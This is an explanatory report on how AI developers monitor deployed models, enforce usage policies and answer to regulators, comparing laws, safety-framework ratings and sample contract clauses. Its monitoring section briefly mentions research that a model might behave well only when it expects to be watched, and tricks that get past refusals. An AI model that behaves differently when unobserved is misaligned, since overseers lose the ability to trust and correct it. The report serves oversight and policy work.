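# Post-deployment accountability for AI developers: what commitments on monitoring, enforcement and regulator engagement should contain

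## What developers are asked to promise about deployed AI, and who asks

Post-deployment accountability covers how developers monitor their AI models after release, respond to misuse and failure, and answer to public authorities. A developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google; EU law calls it a "provider". Governments began asking developers for specific commitments on this in 2023. These were mostly voluntary pledges at first, but since 2025 they have increasingly been legal requirements.

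### From developer to user

A model often reaches people through somebody else. Take a company that sells software for screening job applications. The software sends each CV to a developer's model, gets back a summary and a score, and shows both to a recruiter. The software company is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own work or service. The recruiter is the user. The applicant may never learn that an AI read the CV, but bears the cost if it read it badly. (When someone opens ChatGPT the chain is shorter, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the service.)

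Each party in this chain knows only part of what happened. The developer can see the text that passes through its servers and which customer sent it. The software company knows what the score is for, and only the recruiter knows who got an interview. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) stress that even developers have only partial information about their models in use. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters it runs on, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the developer may see none of that use.

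### Why tests before release leave the question open

Developers test models before release in the conditions they anticipate, but customers then put the models to other uses. Stein and Dunlop add that performance may change when someone connects a model to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee what happens when two AI systems interact. Developers also keep modifying models after release. Illinois's new AI law requires a new public report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the act doesn't define the word. A series of small updates might therefore never trigger a new report.

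Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answer. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 100,000, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Lowering that bound to one a day would take 300 million test conversations without a failure. Those conversations would also have to resemble real use, which becomes harder as new uses and new tools appear.

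Other industries have long had oversight after release. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population after approving them, and transport safety boards investigate crashes. Stein and Dunlop report that transport investigations sharply cut deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective action follows. The healthcare finding is a reason to doubt any commitment that only requires collecting data.

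### Three different promises

Developers tend to fold three promises into one paragraph about "responsible deployment", and it helps to pull them apart.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about a model's use, behaviour and effects after release. A developer might review a sample of medical conversations every week and notice that the latest version gets drug doses wrong when people ask in Spanish. The fault is in the model, and the developer has to fix it even though nobody has broken a rule.

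A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. Policy enforcement is the action the developer takes against customers who break that policy, such as suspending an account that starts producing hundreds of fake bank emails an hour.

Regulator engagement is the developer's dealings with public authorities. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights, the Illinois law would require the developer to report the theft to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

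A company can keep one of these promises and neglect the others. It may ban fraudsters quickly without knowing how its model treats Spanish speakers. The promises can also conflict with people's interests. To find the fake bank emails, a company has to scan what customers write, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom.

### From pledges to statutes

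In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their promises included helping outsiders find and report vulnerabilities and publishing what their models can and cannot do. That October the G7 issued the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks developers to look for incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, under which companies may answer a questionnaire about the code and the OECD publishes their answers.

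The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from May 2024 and cover the most capable general models, known as frontier models. Twenty companies have signed, pledging to publish safety frameworks (documents on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks) and to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks the Seoul text among the least demanding. Outside graders have given most signatories poor marks for how well they have kept the commitments.

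Legislators then wrote much of this into law, usually after dropping the most contested parts. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". In September 2025 he signed the much narrower SB 53, which centres on publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the first text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and amendments in March 2026 brought the act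 close to California's law.

Drafters added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 and later removed them, and New York dropped a similar requirement. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

CSIS attributes this convergence to many of the same people and companies taking part everywhere, rather than to several governments reaching the same answer independently. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups. The shared core therefore shows what governments and industry could both accept, but it is weaker evidence that the core is enough.

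### The instruments in December 2026

The EU and the three US states classify models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU counts a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations. From 10^25 it presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, and the European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. The states' rules start at 10^26.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. China's Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services of any size that are open to the public, and require the company running the service to act against users who break the law and to report them.

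| Instrument | Who is covered | Binding? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers offering such models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk | Yes | Duties since 2 August 2025; AI Office enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Developers that sign | No; one way to show compliance with the Act | July 2025 |
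| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yes | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety duties for models from 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Yes | 22 January 2026 |
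| China Interim Measures on generative AI | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China | Yes | 15 August 2023 |

Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in the state can use. It is harder to tell which developers pass the 10^26 threshold, because outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute. CSIS, relying on the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above it in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. But New York also expects Anthropic to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

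The laws also differ in what they count as harm. Those in California, New York and Illinois target catastrophes, roughly more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, along with dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control. The EU's rules also cover the death of one person and violations of fundamental rights. If the Spanish-language dosing error killed a single patient, it could be a serious incident under the EU's rules but would probably fall outside the three state laws. Monitoring for ordinary failures therefore remains largely voluntary in the United States, at least under AI-specific law. Policy enforcement does too, and the Illinois duties that Crowell & Moring list include nothing on when to suspend a customer.

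The table leaves out a large part of the EU Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. These rules will require the companies that supply such systems to monitor them in use. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the developer at the top of the CV-screening chain has duties under the Act for its model, but the Act does not require the company that turned the model into a hiring tool to monitor that tool.

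CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, explained in September 2026 that the United States has no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers, though the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes false claims about its safeguards. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models, but only before release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, has a clause that would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a planned rewrite would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

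Britain has no entry either. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause and reads it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models.

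### What civil society wants, and the case for light or strict rules

Research groups have mostly asked for more than governments have enacted. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop want governments to compel post-deployment reporting and access for vetted researchers, and each large company to make one senior person answerable for it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), researchers at GovAI, a British centre for AI governance, and others propose safety standards under which developers keep watching for new information about a model's capabilities and uses, and act on it. At the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues propose in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that companies design their own risk management while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University argues for independent studies that the people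 affected by a technology help to design and run.

One argument for light rules is that little is known yet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law lets lawmakers learn more before deciding, with little burden. Another argument is the cost of complying with fifty different rulebooks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December debate that conflicting state requirements weigh most on small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. That is a fair point about AI law in general, but it has less force against the three frontier laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million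 in revenue.

Smaller countries worry about access to AI models. Smith cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Jonathan Reynolds, the UK Business Secretary, told the BBC that forcing developers to accept independent testing might leave Britain without the best models.

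Those who want strict rules reply that people learn little from disclosures nobody can check. SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Britain, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. CSIS draws the same lesson from a case that went well, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only vetted organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have forced that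 decision, and a competitor might have decided otherwise.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers would leave a market that checked up on them. The release figures show some friction, but about nine in ten releases reached Europe without delay. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, the strictest of the three state laws, including its audits. That is decent evidence that a big American market can require verification, but much weaker evidence that Britain can, because it has fewer customers to lose and no frontier developer of its own.

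## Writing a promise that can be checked and costs something to break

SB 53 holds a developer to what it publishes, so the law requires only as much as the developer chose to write down. A company that promises to respond to misuse "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, because it also decides what is appropriate. If it promises to suspend an account within 24 hours of confirming fraud, an auditor can compare the times of confirmation and suspension and show that the company took 40 hours.

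### What a checkable clause has to state

A checkable clause names who acts, what they do, what triggers the action, the deadline and whom they tell. It also specifies what record the company keeps and what happens if nobody acts, both of which matter once something has gone wrong.

Here is a real clause that lacks nearly all of this. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. After an AI safety incident, OpenAI writes, "we may also conduct a retrospective if needed to document key learnings". (A retrospective is a written review of what went wrong.) "We" could be anyone, "may" and "if needed" leave the trigger to the company, and there is no deadline, reader or penalty. OpenAI also keeps a separate incident response plan, which may be much stricter, but the public framework only outlines it. A checkable version could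 run like this:

> The Head of Safety Systems will write a retrospective on every AI safety incident that we report to a public authority or that our staff rate in our top two severity levels. It will give the cause, the number of users affected, and each fix with its owner and due date. The Head will send it to the board's safety committee within 60 days of detection. We will publish it within a further 30 days and mark every redaction. We will keep it, with our log of severity ratings, for five years. If a retrospective is late, we will publish the reason within seven days, and we will not widen access to the model concerned until the committee has received the retrospective.

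The numbers are a matter of judgement, but some choices are less arbitrary. The first trigger, a report to a public authority, creates a record outside the company. If the developer filed twelve reports in a year and published nine retrospectives, it missed three. The second trigger catches incidents below the legal thresholds, but staff could avoid it by rating incidents too low, so the company has to keep the log. The clock starts at detection because the company controls when an investigation ends. Holding back access, as the last sentence requires, costs the company money without a regulator having to act. It also gives staff a reason to file a thin document quickly, so the clause lists what the document must contain.

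Numerical commitments make breaches visible. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary safety framework, and in October 2024 it listed where it had fallen short in the first year, including a round of model evaluations finished three days after the promised three-month interval. If Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly", that delay would not have been a breach. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made evaluations worse. Because both intervals are public, readers can see exactly what changed and judge whether the change was justified.

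### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed scoring of these documents. It covers the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Its 65 weighted criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, with "we will" earning more than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked for consistency.

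Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The team deliberately set a high standard, so 34% is not equivalent to a failing school grade. A company that copied the best clause its peers have already published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

On the criteria closest to post-deployment work, the marks were very uneven:

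| What the raters looked for | Best marks | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that safeguards keep working | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six of twelve at 10% or less |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Nine at 10% or less |
| Incident response and escalation | NVIDIA, 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere at 10% or less |
| Sharing information with governments and peers | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Seven at 25% or less |

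NVIDIA earned its 75% partly by promising regular safety drills. OpenAI got only 10% on information sharing because it mentioned working with governments and industry bodies but didn't say what it would share. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third overall and joint first on information sharing, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also point out that 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers. Such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises, which would make it easier for them to publish ambitious documents.

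### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Judging the wording of a promise is easier than finding out whether a company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) attempts the harder task, using public evidence to score companies on their 2023 pledges. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored at least 60%. The paper attributes part of the problem to the design of the pledges, which were often too vague to settle what would count as keeping them and had no system for monitoring the companies or telling the public what they had done.

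OpenAI scores 83% here but 33% from SaferAI. Both figures can be right, because a company can do well at keeping promises that require little.

The Seoul commitments were more specific, since signatories had to publish a framework by February 2025. At the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had missed at least one part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues later counted six signatories with no published framework, and Mistral still had no full framework in mid-2026.

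That last detail comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of the newer ratings. The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it under 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Grades for information sharing were higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The finding that drew the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

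### What the scores cannot show

SaferAI gave xAI 75% for promising public disclosure of its risk assessments. But xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the standard document describing a model's tests and limits, despite a promise in its framework to share evaluation results. A score based on written promises doesn't show whether a company keeps them. It can also understate what a company does, because a cautious company may do more than it is willing to write down. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell these two cases apart without independent audits.

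Their marks also don't measure the quality of a promised process. A developer could earn full credit for setting a threshold even if it is so high that no model ever reaches it.

The Future of Life Institute's grades include evidence of what companies do, but are harder to reproduce because reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades stay confidential. The indicators also include whether a company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither shows a customer how quickly the company would react to a dangerous fault. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

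Ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Rankings can also change with the evidence a rater chooses. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but raters who also counted research output and model cards put Google DeepMind well ahead. For someone judging a developer's account of its post-deployment work, the line-by-line reasons behind a score are more useful than the total.

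### What three leading developers promise after release

OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. That is a real deadline, but it requires only a decision, and three exceptions let OpenAI conclude that no update is needed. One applies when it plans to release a more capable model within a month, and OpenAI controls its own release plans. For some risks, OpenAI also treats monitoring as the main safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in revising its older *Preparedness Framework*, said it would handle certain risks through its terms of service and by watching for violations after release. The newer document takes the same approach to harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, and describes that approach as still exploratory. Although OpenAI has shifted from testing to monitoring for these risks, it gives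 no figure for how much it monitors or how soon it acts.

The central promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is to publish a risk report every three to six months covering every model the public can use. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to keep its practice consistent with that description "or" to track and report noteworthy deviations. The "or" makes this a duty to disclose, so Anthropic may drop a safeguard if it says so in a later report, although it adds that lasting changes should not raise the risk significantly. It will also commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. A separate compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws covers incident response.

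Google makes the loosest promises of the three. Its responsibility report (Google, 2026) describes a mix of automated systems and human review that looks for misuse of its consumer products. This describes current practice, so Google could stop tomorrow without contradicting it. Google DeepMind's framework used to go further. Version 2.0 listed what the company would draw on after release, including misuse incidents and statistics from its own monitoring, and stated that it "will" update its safety arguments. Version 3.0, of September 2025, replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring" and stated that the safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, and its two main changes, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, were to start tracking some risks earlier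 and to raise the security standard for models that people could misuse.

### Changing the promise

A developer that can rewrite its framework at will can avoid ever breaking it. Some freedom to revise is reasonable because the technology changes and early drafts contain mistakes, so what matters is how the company makes revisions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a change | Board committee reviews material changes | Board approves, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unnamed governance bodies (version 3.0) |
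| When the public learns of it | Up to 30 days after the update | On or before the day it takes effect | Dated versions on its website |
| Reasons | Changelog with justifications for material changes | Changelog in the policy, and marked-up comparisons for most versions | Stelling and colleagues found no clear reason for the weaker wording in version 3.0 |

Part of this comes from SB 53, which requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. No company in the table promises a notice period in which customers or officials could object.

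Anthropic's record shows the limits of openness. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay in certain cases, for instance when it has a clear lead over its rivals. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining itself at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they softened their own commitments. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical and described a moving goalpost. Both reactions seem fair to me, because the published reasons let outsiders argue with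 the decision, but anyone who had relied on the old promise lost it on the day the new version took effect. Anthropic then issued four more versions by 8 July.

A stricter clause on changes could let the developer tighten a promise at once but require 30 days' public notice before loosening one. In that notice, the developer would publish the old and new wording side by side and explain its reasons. It would keep the old terms for models it had already released.

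### What makes a promise binding

The same sentence has different force depending on where the company puts it.

| Form | Who can act on a breach | What the breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, if the pledge deceived consumers | Usually an order first; state fines per violation |
| Framework published under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
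| Signature of the EU Code | AI Office, through the duties in the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Contract | The customer | Damages, often capped, and the lost account |
| Duty written into statute | The authority the law names | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A pledge carries no penalty of its own, so the consequences of breaking one depend largely on how the Federal Trade Commission judges false claims about safeguards. Under its 1983 policy statement, the commission asks whether a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers and whether it matters to their choices. This test favours vague pledges, because no consumer can show that "we may conduct a retrospective" misled them. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it, as it did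 with Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order on privacy.

State attorneys general can move sooner under their own consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge counted each of a million misled subscribers as a violation, the ceiling would be $2.5 billion, far above anything in SB 53. Courts can set the sum much lower, so the figure is more useful as a deterrent than as a forecast.

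SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic has asked Congress for a similar federal law that would make it an explicit violation for a lab to lie about its compliance. The EU also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, regardless of the underlying conduct. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that does so loses its simplest way to prove compliance, and the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

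A contract suits business customers. The firm that sells CV-screening software could require its developer to warn it of a serious fault within 48 hours, and could end the contract or claim damages if the warning came late. The job applicant has no contract with the developer, so has neither remedy. Nor can private individuals sue under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. They can still bring ordinary lawsuits, and the Future of Life Institute notes a growing wave of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over users' suicides. In these cases a published promise may help the claimant show what the company knew it ought to do, though American courts don't generally treat a company's own rules as the legal standard.

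### The sums for a company with $50 billion in turnover

If a developer had a yearly turnover of $50 billion and customers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, the EU could fine it up to 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The company would take in that much in about eleven days. A $1 million penalty in California would be 0.002% of turnover, which the company would take in every ten or eleven minutes.

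The Californian cap applies to each violation, so the wording of a clause affects the total penalty. If the company had promised a retrospective after every reported incident and skipped twelve, the attorney general might count twelve violations and ask for $12 million, or 0.024% of turnover. If the company had written only that it "may" publish retrospectives, there would probably be no violations to count. Stelling and colleagues caution that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

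If keeping a promise means delaying by one month a model that would bring in $10 billion a year, the company loses up to $830 million in revenue. The full EU fine is larger than that, but a company that cared only about money would still release the model if it put the chance of that fine below about 55%. The real break-even point is lower, because revenue isn't profit and some customers would buy a month later. State penalties of $1 million or $3 million are too small to deter the release on their own, but they may still matter because of what comes with them, such as a public lawsuit in which the company has to hand over internal documents.

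### Whether precision scares companies into vagueness

Company lawyers can object that fining companies for breaking their own promises punishes candour and encourages them to promise less. A developer that writes "within 60 days" can lose in court on day 61, while a rival that writes "promptly" is safe.

Some of the record fits that prediction. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework, and a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement became "we may notify". It also dropped specific capability thresholds from a draft when Grok 4 already exceeded the draft's figures for cyberattack skills. OpenAI and Anthropic have each split their promises between a legal compliance document and a voluntary one. Each company says it may go beyond the law in the voluntary document, but SB 53's fine for breaking a framework probably doesn't apply to that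 document. None of this proves that fear of lawsuits was the motive. OpenAI says it split its promises because the laws define catastrophic risk differently and rely on computing-power thresholds that its own framework doesn't use.

Stelling and colleagues answer that exposure to liability is the accountability such documents are meant to provide. That is true, but it won't change a cautious lawyer's advice. It is better to change the incentive. A regulator can set minimum contents, as the EU does through the Code, so that a vague framework fails to meet them. A law can include a safe harbour, a rule that shields developers if they miss a deadline, report it themselves and fix the cause. SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith is a small step in that direction. Companies can also promise specific procedures rather than perfect results. Any developer will break a promise that "no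 user will ever get weapons advice", but it can keep a promise that "a trained reviewer will read every flagged conversation about pathogens within 24 hours" by hiring enough reviewers.

A better argument for loose wording is that rigid rules can distort the work, as Anthropic found when its three-month interval pushed staff towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. This argument is strongest where the science is unsettled, as with the level of capability that should trigger a new safeguard. It is much weaker for clauses that name the person who must act or the board committee that must be told. In SaferAI's ratings, a policy combining the best published clauses would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that companies already know how to write the governance clauses and mostly haven't adopted them.

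## Planning the monitoring of a deployed model

A monitoring plan records what a developer will look for once people are using its model, where and how often it will look, and how it will respond to what it finds. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the model from the last section's developer, its staff can read only a tiny share of them, so the plan has to specify which ones.

Planning works better when the company lists the risks first, chooses a signal for each, finds data that would show the signal, and only then decides how much to check and how often. People who start instead from the server logs, because the company already has them, tend to look for problems where data is plentiful rather than where harm is likely, which is known as the streetlight effect. The plan also needs an owner and a set of findings that oblige the company to act.

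### Listing the risks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for the first step. The team wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They drafted monitoring categories from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and tested the draft in three workshops in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal officials, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. The team then extended its reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories.

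| Category | What the developer watches | Example | A gap or obstacle the team recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the model still works as intended | Wrong drug doses in Spanish after an update | Few reliable answer keys for live outputs |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and consistent | Failed replies at a hospital's busiest hour | Logs scattered across many machines |
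| Human factors | How people use the model and respond to it | Users who stop checking its answers | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A trick that gets past the refusal to help with pathogens | Models that behave well only while someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Customers who break the usage policy | Little tracking of broken terms of service |
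| Large-scale impacts | Effects across society | Many employers rejecting the same applicants because they share a model | Incident logs that miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Across all categories, practitioners complained that they lacked trusted standards, had little incentive to share bad news, and found monitoring expensive. One said it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

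The report is a good record of what practitioners worried about in 2025, but it didn't test any monitoring method and can't rank the risks. Its most interesting result is that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. If so, a developer that built its monitoring list from published research alone would probably watch attackers too closely and ordinary users too little.

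The law supplies some entries. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, partly by using what they have learned from monitoring and near misses. Wrong drug doses would probably not make that list, and the three state laws are about catastrophes, so the company has to add ordinary failures itself. Suppose it chooses three entries: dosing errors in Spanish, help with making pathogens, and CV scores that disadvantage applicants with certain names.

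### Choosing a signal for each risk

A signal is something the developer can observe that would look different if the risk were real. For the dosing errors, it could be the share of sampled Spanish answers that a pharmacist marks as dangerous. User complaints are cheaper to collect, but Rao and colleagues heard that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Patients who don't know the dose was wrong also won't complain about it.

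For pathogens, a company needs to know how many dangerous requests got past its safeguards, and it can only find those by checking conversations in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Refused requests are easier to count, since this can be done automatically, but they are cases in which the safeguard worked. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) also warn, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, that reporting counts of misuse may encourage companies to detect less. A developer that halves its checks will probably find about half as much misuse, and its figures will look better. Any published count should therefore come with the number of conversations checked.

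Rao and colleagues cite research warning that a model could cooperate when it expects monitoring and pursue other aims when it doesn't, which would make signals harder to interpret. Developers can partly address this by monitoring the hidden reasoning that some models write before they reply, a measure the Code also lists. For a model that acts on its own, staff can also compare its account of a task with the record of what it did.

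The CV scores show the limits of any signal inside the developer's own systems, because only the recruiter knows who got an interview.

### Joining three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information that exists after release into three kinds, and different parties hold them:

- Model integration and use covers which companies have built the model into their products, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily they use it. This mostly sits with the host, the company whose servers run the model.
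- Application use covers what happens inside a particular product, such as the kind of task and whether the model can use a web browser. The application's maker usually holds it.
- Incidents and impacts cover harm, near misses and wider social effects. People outside the supply chain often see these best, through surveys, complaints and research.

They argue for combining integration records, application records and surveys because each shows only part of a causal chain. Suppose integration records show that 400 recruitment firms use the same model, which is unremarkable by itself. Application records show that many of those firms reject everyone who scores below 60, which is a defensible policy by itself. A survey finds that applicants with certain names get fewer interviews, but can't show why. Together, these findings suggest a common cause and give a rough idea of how many people it affects.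 They also point to a remedy, because the developer can correct the scoring once instead of leaving 400 firms to discover the bias separately.

Stein and colleagues also want to link information to specific fixes. They think governments should take the lead because companies have little incentive to share what they know, and cite precedents such as payment companies giving aggregated data to the UK's statistics office. Companies would object that figures on use by sector or region reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

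The case for joining the three kinds is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from medicines, transport and healthcare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists linking them systematically as an unsolved problem. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure is limited overall. A developer can't honestly promise to join everything, but it can promise to store a sector and a type of use with each business customer's traffic, so that when somebody reports a biased hiring tool, staff can find other customers using the model for hiring.

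### What the developer cannot see

Four arrangements put conversations partly or wholly out of the developer's reach.

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. The developer can still run automated checks while the model is replying and keep a count of what they find, but nobody can later apply a better check to those conversations or read them to find out what went wrong. If 40 million of 100 million daily conversations fall under such contracts, a clean result from stored logs covers only the other 60 million. The customers missing from the logs may well be the hospitals and banks where errors matter most.

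Companies other than the developer may run the model. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral developed and Microsoft offers on its own servers. Microsoft receives the usage data, and Mistral gets only what their contract entitles it to. A developer can address this with a contract clause requiring the host to run agreed checks and report the totals.

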